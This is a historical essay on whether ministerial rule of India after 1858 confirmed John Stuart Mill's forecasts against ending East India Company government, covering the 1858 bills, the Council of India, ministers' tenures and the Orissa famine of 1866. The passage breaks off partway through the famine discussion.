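# Did Crown Rule of India after 1858 Bear Out John Stuart Mill's Predictions?

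## How was India governed before and after 1858?

Before 1858 the East India Company, a London trading corporation that had acquired an empire, governed the British territories in India under the supervision of a government department. Parliament ended the Company's rule in August 1858, after a large rebellion in India. From then until independence in 1947, a British cabinet minister, the Secretary of State for India, was responsible for the government of India. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior Company official when its rule ended, wrote the Company's defence. He predicted that a minister answerable to Parliament would govern India worse than the Company and its supervisors had together. The two systems were more alike than the change of ruler suggests, and much of the argument over Mill's forecasts is about who drafted orders and who could stop them.

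### The double government

London governed India by letter. The Governor-General and his council in Calcutta, with governors and councils in Madras and Bombay, ran the country and reported what they had done in long official letters, or despatches, which London answered with its own. Both the Court of Directors and the Board of Control shaped London's replies, so critics called the system a "double government". The Court was the Company's governing board. It had twenty-four members until 1853 and eighteen by 1858, most of them elected by the larger shareholders. The Board of Control was a government department that Parliament had set up in 1784 to supervise the Court. In practice, its President made the decisions. An 1856 gazetteer on The Victorian Web describes him as a cabinet member who was "under another name, Secretary of State for India".

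James Cosmo Melvill, the Company's Secretary, explained to a parliamentary inquiry in 1852 how the two bodies dealt with a despatch. The archivist Martin Moir reprints his account in the introduction to Mill's *Writings on India* (1990). A letter came from India with supporting papers, which could be enormous. In a debate recorded in Hansard, the printed record of Parliament, as *The Government of India (No. 3) Bill*, the radical MP John Bright cited an 1845 revenue despatch that came with 46,000 pages. Clerks lithographed a summary for the Company's Chairman and Deputy Chairman (the Chairs) and for the committee of directors that handled the subject. The official in charge of the department then discussed the letter with the Chairs, took their instructions unless the matter was routine, and drafted a reply.

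The Chairs initialled the draft and sent it informally to the President of the Board, a step officials called "previous communication". He could suggest changes, and the Chairs accepted all, some or none of them. The other directors saw the draft only after this. The committee had it for about a week before discussing it, and the full Court usually took another week before its own debate. A director who disagreed with the majority could record a dissent. The Court then officially sent the draft and any dissents to the Board, which had two months by law to approve or alter the draft and gave reasons for any alteration. The directors could protest, but the Board's answer was final. At least thirteen directors then signed the despatch, and it went to India. Important questions could be dealt with ahead of others, and Melvill said that replies often arrived within six months of the original letter.

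It is hard to establish how often the Board overruled the Company. Mill told the 1852 inquiry that the Board changed the substance of fewer than one in a hundred Company drafts. He also admitted that the Chairs seldom sent up a draft that they knew the President opposed, so his figure leaves out any changes they had already made to suit the President. Based on spot checks in the archive, Moir suggests that the Board altered most of Mill's drafts on political business at least slightly.

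Distance limited both the directors and the Board, because the Government of India had usually acted before London heard about it. Mill testified that London could cancel an improper appointment or control salaries, but that after a large political measure it could do little except criticise and lay down a principle for the next case. Internal reforms, such as changes to land revenue or schooling, left more time for consultation beforehand.

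The President could send orders on war and diplomacy through the Secret Committee, which consisted of the two Chairs and one senior director. The other directors had no part in these orders. According to the catalogue of The National Archives, the Board drafted most secret despatches from 1784 onwards, and the Company's staff drafted the rest. The committee had once put forward a fair number of secret drafts, but by 1856 it did so only occasionally, on minor business. John Kaye, who joined the Company's office that year, concluded that "The President of the Board was in reality the Secret Committee." A minister was therefore already directing India on questions of war and peace before 1858, with no expert body able to restrain him.

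The Company had also stopped trading. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, after which it was an administrative body that still paid dividends. Parliament had renewed the Company's governing powers for about twenty years at a time and reviewed them at each renewal, but in 1853 it set no new term. The Company would hold India in trust for the Crown until Parliament decided otherwise, so a government could propose to abolish it in any session. The directors still drafted ordinary despatches, controlled a large share of appointments and could recall a Governor-General.

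### Three bills in one session

The rebellion of 1857 prompted the end of Company rule. S. N. Singh writes in *The Council of India, 1858-1919* (1955), the fullest study of the body that replaced the Company's directors, that the public wanted someone to blame and chose the Company, "with some justice and much injustice". By the end of 1857 the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, was preparing a bill to transfer the Company's powers to the Crown. The directors replied with a petition to Parliament, drafted by Mill, which reached the Commons on 9 February 1858.

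Palmerston introduced his bill three days later. In his speech, printed in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 12 February, he said he was criticising the system of government, not accusing the Company of misconduct. He complained that an important despatch had "to oscillate between Cannon Row and the India House", the offices of the Board and the Company, and that MPs blamed the government for decisions it did not fully control. He proposed a President with a council of eight. The Crown would appoint the council members for eight-year terms from among former directors and men who had served or lived in India. The President could overrule them on everything except increased spending from Indian revenue, which would require the agreement of four members. Singh records a majority of 145 for the proposal.

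Palmerston lost office within days over the Conspiracy to Murder Bill, which targeted foreign plotters in England and had nothing to do with India. Lord Derby's Conservatives took over. Many of them had voted against Palmerston's plan because they thought it dangerous to weaken authority in India during a revolt. On 26 March Benjamin Disraeli, their leader in the Commons, used the same reasoning to argue against the Company. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for that day, he said the vote on Palmerston's plan had so damaged the Company that it could no longer cope.

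Disraeli's bill gave the minister a council of eighteen. The Crown would name nine, nearly all of them to represent particular services, such as the civil service of Bengal or the army of Madras. About 5,000 electors, including people with ten years' service in India and investors in Indian railways or Company stock, would choose four more. The parliamentary voters of London, Manchester, Liverpool, Glasgow and Belfast would elect the last five, one for each city. Moir writes that Parliament was plainly not going to accept anything so elaborate. In April the government dropped the main provisions and asked the Commons to settle the principles by resolution first.

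The House had agreed on five resolutions by 17 June, as Hansard shows. They called for the Crown to take over at once and for one responsible minister to hold all the powers of the Company and the Board. He would have a partly nominated and partly elected council of twelve to fifteen members, most with experience of India. The government presented a third bill the same day, and Lord Stanley, by now President of the Board of Control, took it through the Commons. After a last letter from the Chairs, again drafted by Mill, the government added protection for the Indian revenues.

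Stanley's bill had passed the Commons by 9 July, when a member of the previous government formally withdrew Palmerston's. According to Hansard, he observed that many clauses of Palmerston's bill appeared word for word in Stanley's, except in the part on the Council. Both parties had accepted the abolition of the Company within weeks, and they spent most of the session debating who should sit on the Council to advise the minister and how independent its members should be. The bill became law on 2 August, and the Company's government of India ended a month later.

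### The Secretary of State, the Council of India and the Viceroy

*An Act for the better Government of India* (1858) gave the Secretary of State the powers of both the directors and the Board. Stanley was the first to hold the post. A new Council of India, with fifteen members, sat with him in London. The Crown named eight of them, and the outgoing directors chose the other seven from among past and present directors. Most members had to have served or lived in India for at least ten years, and none could sit in Parliament. The Secretary of State, the Council and the permanent officials together made up the India Office.

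After 1858, letters from Calcutta were addressed to the Secretary of State. In the Commons debate on the third bill, recorded in Hansard, Stanley said he meant to divide the Council into six committees, each with two members and a head clerk, which would draft the replies. Each draft then went to the Secretary of State. Either he or the committee could refer it to the full Council, which met every week. If he did not bring it to a meeting, he had to leave it in the Council room for seven days, where any member could read it and write an opinion in a minute book. If a majority wrote against it, he could in most cases still send it, but he had to record his reasons. Some decisions, chiefly on spending Indian revenue, needed a majority vote. The Secretary of State alone signed the final letter, where thirteen directors had signed before, and no second office had to approve the text.

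In March 1859, Stanley described in Parliament how the system worked (Hansard). Questions went first to a committee, drafts generally lay on the Council's table for a week, and despatches that had gone through this process were marked "considered in Council". He said he had adapted the arrangements of the Company's directors. Arnold Kaminsky, a historian of the India Office, also writes in *British India Office, The* that staff and committees carried over from the Company, and that for the first years the change was one of form. Stanley's successor, Sir Charles Wood, made a less visible change in 1859 by giving the writing of despatches mainly to the heads of the office's departments. The minister's permanent officials now wrote the first draft of a reply, which the Company's officials had done before 1858.

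The Secretary of State could bypass the ordinary procedure in two ways. In an urgent case, he could send an order immediately if he recorded why and told the Council's members. He could also send orders of the type once sent through the Secret Committee without showing them to the Council or giving reasons, unless they needed a Council majority. Stanley defended this second power as a continuation of what Presidents of the Board had done for two generations, but added that a minister who used it habitually, when nothing urgently required secrecy, would violate the spirit of the Act.

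Stanley was soon answering questions about his own use of the secret route. On 9 December 1858 he had sent a despatch to Lord Canning, the Governor-General, which one MP considered deeply injudicious in tone. The Council's Political Committee had read and approved the draft, and Stanley sent it by the secret route because the earlier correspondence on the subject had gone that way. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that he had shown it to members of the Council but had not submitted it for their consideration. When another MP asked whether a despatch that concerned neither war nor foreign relations could lawfully be sent this way, Stanley only repeated that the previous letters had been. The episode shows how easily a minister could choose the route that gave the full Council no vote and no occasion to protest, though it does not prove that Stanley wanted to avoid his advisers, since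 some of them had approved the text.

Much less changed in India. The Crown now appointed the Governor-General directly, where previously the directors had appointed him with royal approval. As the monarch's representative, he also became known as the Viceroy. He kept his executive council, the Council of India, which Parliament renamed to avoid confusion with the new body in London. Palmerston had said that under his version of the reform, the only difference for India would be the signature on the next despatch. Stanley likewise presented the third bill as a way to supervise the Government of India from London, and expected the men in India to carry the real burden.

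Mill worked within this system for thirty-five years. He joined the Company's London office in 1823, aged seventeen, and drafted some 1,700 despatches, most of them about relations with the Indian princes. From 1856 he headed the office that prepared them. He was therefore defending his employer, and his own post, when he wrote the Company's case in 1858, though he left with a pension of £1,500 a year and turned down a seat on the new Council. He thought the Company's supporters had saved many of its principles in the final Act, but told a friend that July that the change was still "much for the worse".

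## What exactly did Mill predict?

Mill made most of his predictions in *The Petition of the East-India Company* in February 1858, though he never drew up a list of them. He repeated and sharpened them in an April report from the directors to the Company's shareholders, in five short anonymous pamphlets, and in the letter of 23 June about Stanley's bill. He wrote all of these as the Company's advocate. By the time he returned to the subject in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he had retired and was writing under his own name. He was no milder, which suggests that he had believed the case he made for his employer. One of the pamphlets, *Observations on the Proposed Council of India*, is missing from Mill's own list of his publications. The editors of his *Collected Works* attribute it to him because his library held it with the others and it matches them in approach and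 manner.

Across these texts Mill made six forecasts. Ministers would know little about India and soon move on. Parliament would ignore the country. Private interests would get their way with the minister, and the parties would use Indian questions against each other. The minister's advisory council would have no power, and political favour would corrupt appointments. Mill also claimed that ministerial rule would be worse than the double government. That claim could be false even if all six forecasts came true, since the old system might have had the same faults.

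The petition also gave a more immediate warning. Mill wrote that Indians would take the Company's abolition in the middle of a revolt as a sign that Britain was about to drop its religious neutrality, and that serious fear of this could set off a general rising. This warning was about the timing of the change, so it cannot be used to judge how ministers governed afterwards.

### Why answering to Parliament would not help

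Mill thought supporters of the transfer misunderstood why responsible government works when they argued that Parliament would punish a minister for governing badly. In England, he wrote in the pamphlet *A President in Council the Best Government for India*, it works because people know their own affairs and have to live with the results. They object in newspapers, petitions and public meetings, often before a measure takes effect. He expected that the British public would usually hear of an Indian measure only after the government had acted, when reversing it might do more harm than leaving it alone. The documents needed to judge it would come out much later, if at all.

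In *Observations*, Mill added that the results of an Indian policy might take years to appear. By then the minister would have left office, and nobody could easily separate his work from that of his predecessors and successors. Instead, he had to fear a debate in the Commons, which he could usually avoid by giving way to whoever was threatening it. Mill wrote that the minister's "responsibility will not be to Parliament, but to a few speakers in Parliament."

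In 1861 Mill wrote that responsibility to anyone other than the governed "is as likely to produce evil as good". He expected British public pressure on the minister to be both weak and one-sided, because the people who could reach a British audience were those with money, friends in England and a common language. Weak pressure alone would make little difference, but a public that heard one side and acted on it could make bad government worse. He allowed that parliamentary control had one real benefit. Ministers had to defend themselves in public, and among thousands of ignorant listeners there might be one or two whose judgment was worth having.

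Mill's argument assumes that India was among the dependencies not ready for representative government, a premise many readers will now reject. The only choice he saw was therefore "a choice of despotisms". Someone who rejects that premise but accepts everything he wrote about responsibility should conclude that the government of India ought to have answered to Indians.

### The intermediate body

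Mill's alternative was an "intermediate body", a standing organisation of experts that administers a dependency under the ministry's supervision. In *A Constitutional View of the India Question*, he argued that Britain already ran most of its local affairs this way. The corporation of Trinity House looked after the lighthouses, boards of guardians managed poor relief, and company directors ran the railways, all with some government oversight. He wrote that if "double government" was a fault, judges should stop using juries.

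His next pamphlet, *Practical Observations on the First Two of the Proposed Resolutions*, distinguished supervising from administering. The President of the Board of Control already made the final decision on almost everything. Mill predicted that if a minister also took over the Company's work of initiating business, filling the highest posts in India and writing the orders, he would both propose and decide, and no one else would have a responsible share in running India.

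In 1861 Mill expected an intermediate body to govern India better than a ministry because it had no one to serve but the governed and little to gain from governing them badly. Its members also had made India their career, would keep their places when a ministry fell, and could argue India's case when Parliament came under pressure from other interests. He thought the ministry should keep only a right to inspect and a veto.

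Mill accepted the objection that such a body does not answer to the governed either, and wrote that "real good government is not compatible with the conditions of the case". He claimed only that an expert body would have better motives than a cabinet minister. His British comparisons are also weaker than he suggested. He listed the colonial cabinets as intermediate bodies, but these answered to colonial parliaments, whereas Indians had no say in who became a director of the Company.

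### Ignorant ministers, soon replaced

Mill expected the minister for India to be a party politician who owed his place to rank or skill in debate. India would be one of his smaller concerns, since governing it well would do little to keep his party in power. In the April report, Mill wrote that such a man would normally leave office at about the time he had learned the work. *A President in Council* says ministers would change "every two or three years". Mill granted that a minister might occasionally have held high office in India, but thought one man's knowledge of so large a subject insufficient, and even dangerous if he relied on it too much.

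Much of this is easy to check. Mill was right if Secretaries of State served for two or three years on average and usually arrived with no experience of India. Showing that their ignorance did damage is harder, because it requires cases in which a minister overruled better-informed advisers who turned out to be right.

### An inattentive Parliament

Mill thought MPs had neither the time nor the motive to study India. In the report to the shareholders, he predicted that they would remain as "indifferent and inattentive" as before and would leave everything to the minister. He noted that the first two bills would make this worse by barring members of the new council from the Commons, which would then lose some of the few people who could inform it.

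Mill wrote in 1861 that the British would interfere now and then, "and almost always in the wrong place". His example was the demand in England that government schools in India offer Bible teaching to pupils who wanted it. This seemed fair to English Protestants, but Mill thought Indian parents would see it as an attempt to convert their children, and that the result might endanger the schools and even the government.

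Empty benches, rushed debates and long gaps between inquiries would support Mill's forecast, while regular debates among well-informed MPs would refute it. But he could count both neglect and interference as proof. In a letter of 8 July 1858 to Henry Chapman, a friend in Australian politics, he wrote that governing India tolerably would become impossible if Parliament made a practice of interfering. A fair test must therefore count against him any case in which Parliament intervened with good information and Indians were better off as a result.

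### Private interests

The petition predicted that people who knew nothing of India, or just enough to fool those who knew less, would constantly ask the minister for things, often for reasons unrelated to governing India well. Mill thought public opinion would not protect the minister, because it followed whoever took the most trouble to influence it, and this would generally be someone with a private interest.

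In 1861 Mill wrote mainly about English settlers. He thought they regarded any protection of Indians against them as an injury, and that their complaints would find sympathetic readers at home. A government that wanted to resist them would usually find it easier, and safer in Parliament, to give in. He expected powerful Indians to seek support in Britain too. A deposed ruler or a group of landholders could find advocates in the British press and Parliament, while the peasants they had exploited could not.

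Britain's manufacturers fit Mill's description, in the April report, of societies that represented class interests and had agents in Parliament, though he did not mention the manufacturers in these passages.

The most useful cases for testing this forecast are conflicts between an organised British interest and either the Government of India or most of the Indians affected. Such a case supports Mill only if the British interest won because pressure in London moved the minister. If settlers won by pressing officials in Calcutta, the episode might show bad government without showing that a minister responsible to Parliament had caused it. If ministers repeatedly refused well-connected lobbies, that would be strong evidence against Mill.

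### Party motives

Mill expected Parliament to take up India mainly when doing so could hurt a minister. He thought the opposition would choose Indian issues for the political damage they could do in London, and MPs would vote according to whether they wanted the government to stay in office. In *A President in Council*, he also feared that Indian policy would change whenever a minister moved to another post or lost office.

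Either of these effects could occur without the other. The first would appear in debates and votes if MPs divided by party on questions about which the parties had no settled disagreement. The second would appear in India if a new ministry reversed its predecessor's policy. Long agreement between the parties would count against both effects, but it would not show that the agreed policy was good. An issue that both parties ignored would also fit Mill's forecast about inattention.

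### A powerless Council

Everyone in 1858 assumed that the minister would have advisers. Mill asked whether they would restrain him or shield him from blame. In the petition, he warned that a body "which is not a check, will be a screen". He thought a screen was worse than no council, because a minister could not blame his clerks for a decision but could tell Parliament that a board of experienced men had supported him, even if they had played no real part in it.

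Most of his argument concerned office procedure. "The forms of business are the real constitution of India", he wrote in the April report. The minister would always have the final decision, so the Council could only influence him, and its influence depended on when he heard from it. Comments made before he had decided would help him, but the same comments on a finished despatch would look like opposition. Mill expected that members who saw only finished despatches would soon stop objecting, and that the job would then attract people who did not mind this arrangement.

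Mill therefore wanted the Council to write the despatches and the minister to revise them, as the directors and the Board had done. He also wanted the Council to control the office staff, because otherwise the minister would settle everything important with his officials. Most members should be chosen by someone other than the minister. The Council should be large enough to cover the different provinces and services and to feel able to resist the minister, which he thought eighteen members would be more willing to do than six or eight. When the minister overruled the Council, he should have to give his reasons in writing.

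In his later pamphlets Mill proposed a simpler model, the Governor-General's council in Calcutta. The Governor-General discussed business with colleagues he had not chosen and normally followed the majority, but he could overrule them if he recorded his reasons. Mill saw no sign that this had weakened strong Governors-General, and he wanted the minister in London to work under the same rule.

Stanley made the opposite forecast. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that a minister was much more likely to rely too much on the Council than to neglect it, because English politicians preferred to shift responsibility onto others and the minister would almost certainly lack the necessary knowledge. He and Mill agreed that a minister might hide behind his advisers, but disagreed about who would really have made the decision.

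The history of particular decisions would settle this. Mill was right if ministers decided policy before consulting the Council, bypassed it when they expected opposition, and cited it in Parliament when it agreed with them. He was wrong if Council members wrote the policy or made ministers abandon theirs. A small number of formal protests proves little, because members may have agreed with the minister, given up, or persuaded him earlier.

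### Corrupted appointments

Mill claimed in the petition that hardly any government in history had appointed officials on merit as consistently as the Company's. He said this was because the people who gave out Indian posts belonged to no party and did not need votes in Parliament. A minister needed supporters and votes, and could use jobs to reward friends or quiet opponents.

Mill gave a more detailed account in 1861. Under the double government, the Crown in practice chose the Governor-General, who usually had no friends or relations in the Indian service and could promote its members fairly. The directors had such connections but did not make those promotions. Mill feared that the families who supplied Viceroys would now start sending their sons into the service. Competitive examinations, which had already replaced nomination by the directors, would keep out the stupid sons but could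 not stop a Viceroy from later favouring the others.

Mill was most worried about senior posts. The East India Company reserved these for men who had gone to India young and worked their way up, and he wanted the rule kept for every post except the Viceroy's. He predicted that once the government made a few exceptions, influential people would never stop asking for more. He thought that treating Indian posts as favours would begin the "decline and fall" of British rule.

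Mill's forecast would be borne out if well-connected outsiders got senior posts or men with political friends were promoted quickly. It would count heavily against the forecast if the service continued to recruit by examination and fill its higher posts from within. Mill wanted the Viceroy to come from outside the service, so the appointment of politicians to that post is not evidence either way. It matters, though, whether the government chose them for their ability.

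### The Ellenborough despatch

Mill took an example from a row in Parliament in the spring of 1858 and worked through it in the pamphlet *The Moral of the India Debate*. Lord Canning, the Governor-General, had proclaimed the confiscation of land rights in Oudh, a recently annexed kingdom at the centre of the rebellion. Lord Ellenborough, then President of the Board of Control and a former Governor-General, condemned the proclamation in a harsh despatch. He sent the despatch through the Secret Committee, so the Court of Directors had no chance to discuss it. The Spectator of 8 May 1858 printed a complaint that the directors knew nothing of the despatch when private MPs already had it.

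Mill agreed with Ellenborough that confiscation was wrong, but objected that the minister had judged Canning, who was known for resisting demands for vengeance, on one act that Canning had not yet explained. He also objected that stopping the policy halfway lost any good it might have done without gaining the benefits of a different one. A few days later the directors, who had not seen Ellenborough's despatch, drafted instructions on the same humane principles in calmer language. When they learned of the censure, they passed a vote of confidence in Canning's intentions. Mill presented the two responses as a direct comparison between the two kinds of government.

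He then turned to Parliament. John Bright had asked for the despatch, and Ellenborough produced it, which turned a private reprimand into a public attack on the Governor-General during a war. On 10 May the MP Edward Cardwell gave notice of a motion, printed in Hansard, that criticised the government for sending and publishing the despatch. Ellenborough lost his post. By Mill's count the debate took one night in the Lords and three in the Commons, and at least half of it was about whether Lord Derby's minority government should survive.

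Others at the time saw it the same way. In Hansard's *Adjourned Debate, Second Night*, one MP told the House they were fighting over "not the happiness of India, but the government of this country". The Spectator wrote on 15 May that the Indian question had become "entirely merged in the question of Ministers". The debate ended on 21 May, when, according to Hansard, the House allowed Cardwell's motion and a rival amendment supporting Canning's earlier policy to be withdrawn.

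Mill pointed out that this was a rare case in which parliamentary responsibility had worked, because a minister had lost office. But he thought it had done too much harm. The dispute had exposed British divisions during a revolt, and any vote would have looked in India like a judgment on Canning or on clemency. He wanted decisions to be checked earlier, through discussion in a council room.

The episode is good evidence for Mill's forecast about party motives. It is weaker support for his case for the Company, because it happened under the double government, while the directors were still in office. Mill replied that Ellenborough had bypassed the directors and so had acted as every minister would under the new system, but the old system had allowed him to do this. Mill's complaint about publicity is also hard to reconcile with his view in 1861 that publicity was the main benefit of parliamentary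 control.

### The comparative claim

Mill called government by a minister responsible to Parliament "about the worst" way to rule a dependency. In the April report, he supported this with the history of the British colonies. Ministers in London had governed them under Parliament's control, had lost the American ones, and had stopped attracting general criticism only after letting the important colonies run their own affairs. This history is some evidence against rule by ministers, but not much evidence for rule by an expert body, since it was self-government that had helped the colonies.

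Mill's argument also required the Company to have made a large difference, but his accounts of its influence are hard to reconcile. In the petition he stressed that ministers already had the deciding voice, because he wanted them to share any blame for the rebellion. A few months later he described the loss of the Company as a "great and fatal change". The two statements are consistent only if the power to write the first draft mattered a great deal, even when a minister could alter every word. Mill believed it did, but the Chairs' habit of holding back drafts that the President opposed suggests that it mattered less than he thought.

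The record supports Mill's claim that Crown rule would be worse than Company rule only if it shows faults that were new or clearly worse after 1858, or decisions that the Company's directors could have prevented. A minister who knew nothing of India and soon left office confirms Mill's forecast about ignorance, but isn't evidence that Crown rule was worse if Presidents of the Board of Control had been just as ignorant and left just as quickly. The comparison also depends on whether the Company was as disinterested as Mill claimed.

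### How the forecasts changed with the bills

Mill's forecasts depended on what Parliament set up in the Company's place. In April he saw no important difference between Palmerston's bill and Disraeli's, and wrote that either would be "a calamity to India". Palmerston's bill left procedure to the minister and his council, which in practice meant the minister would decide it. Mill gave the bill some credit for requiring half the council to agree to extra spending. Disraeli's bill set procedures, but Mill thought them useless. The council had no regular meetings, and individual members could only object to despatches that the minister had already written. To call a meeting themselves, six members had to sign what amounted to a declaration of opposition.

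Mill was much more positive about Stanley's bill. Most members of its Council would have experience in India, the government would choose only some of them, and the minister could not dismiss them. In the letter of 23 June, Mill accepted that this Council met "to a considerable extent" the conditions for governing India well.

In the letter, Mill was much less happy with the Council's functions. The bill still did not provide for regular meetings, and members would see a despatch only after the minister had approved it. Mill asked for the Calcutta system, with the minister doing all ordinary business in Council. He wanted the Council to have a veto on spending, a part in senior office appointments, and a say in the matters then reserved for the Secret Committee, which he blamed for some of the worst disasters in Indian history. He also asked that two-thirds of members should have served or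 lived in India.

Stanley replied in the Commons the next day. According to Hansard, he promised weekly meetings and was willing to consider the two-thirds rule, but would not require the minister to consult the Council on everything. The government later also gave the Council a vote on Indian revenue. In the letter to Chapman that July, Mill wrote that the change was still for the worse, though less bad than had at first seemed likely, and that the Company's attackers felt more beaten than its defenders did.

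By 1861 Mill had dropped this caution. He wrote that Britain had abolished its intermediate body and that both countries would "pay a severe penalty", and he did not mention the Council of India in that chapter. He had aimed his strongest language about despotic ministers at two bills that never became law, so it would be unfair to test the Act against it. The 1861 version is a fairer test, since he knew by then what Parliament had passed. Whichever version is used, the result depends partly on how strong the Council was. If it was strong and India was well governed, Mill's forecasts were wrong but his theory was not refuted, because he had asked for a strong Council. Good government under a weak Council would count against both the forecasts and the theory.

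### The seat Mill refused

Stanley offered Mill a place on the first Council of India. Mill had already told the Italian historian Pasquale Villari, in a letter of 8 July 1858, that he was not much inclined to join the new administration and would probably retire. The Council made a second offer when it first had a vacancy to fill, sending Mill's friend and former colleague William Thornton, who described the visit in *John Stuart Mill; His Life and Works* (1873). Thornton saw at once that he could not persuade Mill. Mill's wife had died in November 1858, and Thornton thought Mill was too distressed to face public life.

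In his *Autobiography*, Mill gave a political explanation. Parliament, he wrote, had turned India into something "to be scrambled for by the second and third class of English parliamentary politicians". Another test of his forecast about ministers is therefore whether leading politicians wanted the India Office or left it to lesser ones. He expected a seat on the Council under such a system to bring him only "useless vexation and waste of effort".

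Both explanations may be true, since grief cannot account for the first refusal, which came before Mill's wife died. He also admitted that he had given enough of his life to India and was glad to take his pension. His refusal is therefore weak evidence about the Council, though it shows that he was unwilling to spend his time on it. He added that nothing since had made him regret the decision. He died in 1873, so he could only have been judging the first few years of Crown rule.

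## Were the ministers ignorant of India and soon replaced?

Twenty-seven men served as Secretary of State for India between August 1858 and August 1947. Some returned to the post, so there were thirty-three terms in all. In *The British India Office*, Kaminsky calls Sir Charles Wood the first holder, but Lord Stanley had already served for ten months.

| Secretary of State | In office | Length |
|---|---|---|
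| Lord Stanley | Aug 1858 – Jun 1859 | 10 months |
| Sir Charles Wood | Jun 1859 – Feb 1866 | 6 years 8 months |
| Earl de Grey | Feb 1866 – Jun 1866 | 4 months |
| Viscount Cranborne | Jul 1866 – Mar 1867 | 8 months |
| Sir Stafford Northcote | Mar 1867 – Dec 1868 | 1 year 9 months |
| Duke of Argyll | Dec 1868 – Feb 1874 | 5 years 2 months |
| Marquess of Salisbury (formerly Cranborne) | Feb 1874 – Apr 1878 | 4 years 1 month |
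| Viscount Cranbrook | Apr 1878 – Apr 1880 | 2 years 1 month |
| Marquess of Hartington | Apr 1880 – Dec 1882 | 2 years 8 months |
| Earl of Kimberley | Dec 1882 – Jun 1885 | 2 years 6 months |
| Lord Randolph Churchill | Jun 1885 – Jan 1886 | 7 months |
| Earl of Kimberley | Feb 1886 – Jul 1886 | 5 months |
| Viscount Cross | Aug 1886 – Aug 1892 | 6 years |
| Earl of Kimberley | Aug 1892 – Mar 1894 | 1 year 7 months |
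| Henry Fowler | Mar 1894 – Jun 1895 | 1 year 3 months |
| Lord George Hamilton | Jul 1895 – Oct 1903 | 8 years 3 months |
| St John Brodrick | Oct 1903 – Dec 1905 | 2 years 2 months |
| John Morley | Dec 1905 – Nov 1910 | 4 years 11 months |
| Earl of Crewe | Nov 1910 – Mar 1911 | 4 months |
| Viscount Morley | Mar 1911 – May 1911 | 3 months |
| Marquess of Crewe | May 1911 – May 1915 | 4 years |
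| Austen Chamberlain | May 1915 – Jul 1917 | 2 years 2 months |
| Edwin Montagu | Jul 1917 – Mar 1922 | 4 years 8 months |
| Viscount Peel | Mar 1922 – Jan 1924 | 1 year 10 months |
| Lord Olivier | Jan 1924 – Nov 1924 | 9 months |
| Earl of Birkenhead | Nov 1924 – Oct 1928 | 3 years 11 months |
| Viscount Peel | Oct 1928 – Jun 1929 | 8 months |
| William Wedgwood Benn | Jun 1929 – Aug 1931 | 2 years 3 months |
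| Sir Samuel Hoare | Aug 1931 – Jun 1935 | 3 years 9 months |
| Marquess of Zetland | Jun 1935 – May 1940 | 4 years 11 months |
| Leo Amery | May 1940 – Jul 1945 | 5 years 2 months |
| Lord Pethick-Lawrence | Aug 1945 – Apr 1947 | 1 year 8 months |
| Earl of Listowel | Apr 1947 – Aug 1947 | 4 months |

The ministers' average term was two years and eight months, and the median was about two years and two months. Mill was right to predict a change "every two or three years". Counting each man's terms together raises the average to three years and three months.

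Terms varied widely around the averages. Ten lasted less than a year, while another ten lasted four years or more and together covered about 54 of the 89 years. Mill's remark that a minister would leave at about the time he had learned the work fits Fowler, but not Wood, Cross or Hamilton.

Ministers had also changed often before Crown rule. The Board of Control had thirty presidential terms between 1784 and 1858, averaging about two and a half years each, and six Presidents served in the last six and a half years. Mill correctly predicted that the turnover he had watched for decades would continue, but this does not support his claim that Crown rule would be worse. A new Secretary of State did have more to take on than a new President, because his office had also inherited the directors' work.

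### What the ministers knew

Only one of the twenty-seven ministers, Lord Zetland, had governed any part of India, as Governor of Bengal from 1917 to 1922. At least five others had been to India before taking office. Stanley, Churchill, Montagu and Hoare had travelled there, and Amery had spent his early childhood there. Most of the rest seem to have known India only from papers and conversation. Cranborne, for example, had toured the Cape, Australia and New Zealand as a young man, but not India.

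More of them had gained experience of Indian affairs in London. Wood had been President of the Board of Control for more than two years in the 1850s. De Grey, Kimberley, Hamilton and Montagu had been junior ministers at the India Office, and five men returned as Secretary of State after an earlier term. This experience was useful, but it was not what Mill meant by knowledge of India.

Mill was wrong about the quality of the ministers. He had expected second- and third-class politicians to scramble for the post, but Salisbury was later Prime Minister three times, and six of the twenty-seven ministers later became Foreign Secretary. However, three of those six moved there directly from the India Office, which fits Mill's worry that ministers would leave the post for other ones.

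### The Orissa famine

None of this shows that the ministers' ignorance did any harm. The famine of 1866 in Orissa, a coastal province that the government of Bengal ran from Calcutta, is a harder test of whether it did. The rains failed in the autumn of 1865, when Wood was Secretary of State. De Grey succeeded him in February 1866, and Cranborne took over in July. Northcote held the office by the time Parliament debated the famine in August 1867.

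Officials in Orissa gave early warnings. In October 1865 a district officer named Barlow asked Calcutta to reduce landlords' payments because the rice crop had almost completely failed. According to The Spectator's *The Famine in Orissa*, the Board of Revenue, the department in Calcutta that handled the land tax, refused and stopped him from investigating the losses, since an inquiry might raise hopes. It also issued rules for scarcity, which required officials to publish grain prices, pay relief workers in cash, and rely mainly on private charity if people starved. The government of Bengal approved these rules in December.

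On 31 January 1866 the Commissioner of Orissa, T. E. Ravenshaw, telegraphed for permission to spend public money on rice. The Board refused the next day without consulting Sir Cecil Beadon, the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal. It said merchants would bring the rice themselves if there was a profit to be made. Beadon toured Orissa in February and reported no famine. Soon afterwards the winds changed, making it very hard to land supplies on the coast. The Board sent its first cargo only after Ravenshaw reported, on 28 May, that the troops were close to starving. By 1 September about five million pounds of rice had reached a population of three million, which The Spectator calculated as less than two pounds per person.

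MPs generally put the number of dead at about 750,000, a quarter of the population. The official commission of inquiry would not say this proportion was too high, and the BBC's *Viewpoint* gives one million. Some of these deaths were probably unavoidable. The commission thought that even if the government had foreseen the whole disaster, feeding Orissa would have strained its resources. But there was rice elsewhere, and the nationalist Dadabhai Naoroji later pointed out that India exported more than 200 million pounds of it to Britain in 1866.

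### What London knew and did

Cranborne took office on 6 July 1866, when the Bengal government had begun to import rice but the worst weeks of the famine were still to come. Thirteen days later he presented the Indian budget. In Hansard's *East India Revenue Accounts* he apologises for following Wood, who probably had more experience of India than any other minister. When an MP asked about Orissa on 26 July, Cranborne replied, according to Hansard, that he could not give "anything like an exact account" of the relief measures. He still claimed, falsely and without the information to judge, that the government's activity was "fully equal to the lamentable emergency".

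The rest of London knew no more. When a telegram in October reported that half the people of Orissa had died, The Spectator's *The Catastrophe in Bengal* said this "must be a lie". The figure was too high, but the paper's disbelief shows how little well-informed readers had heard about the famine in a year.

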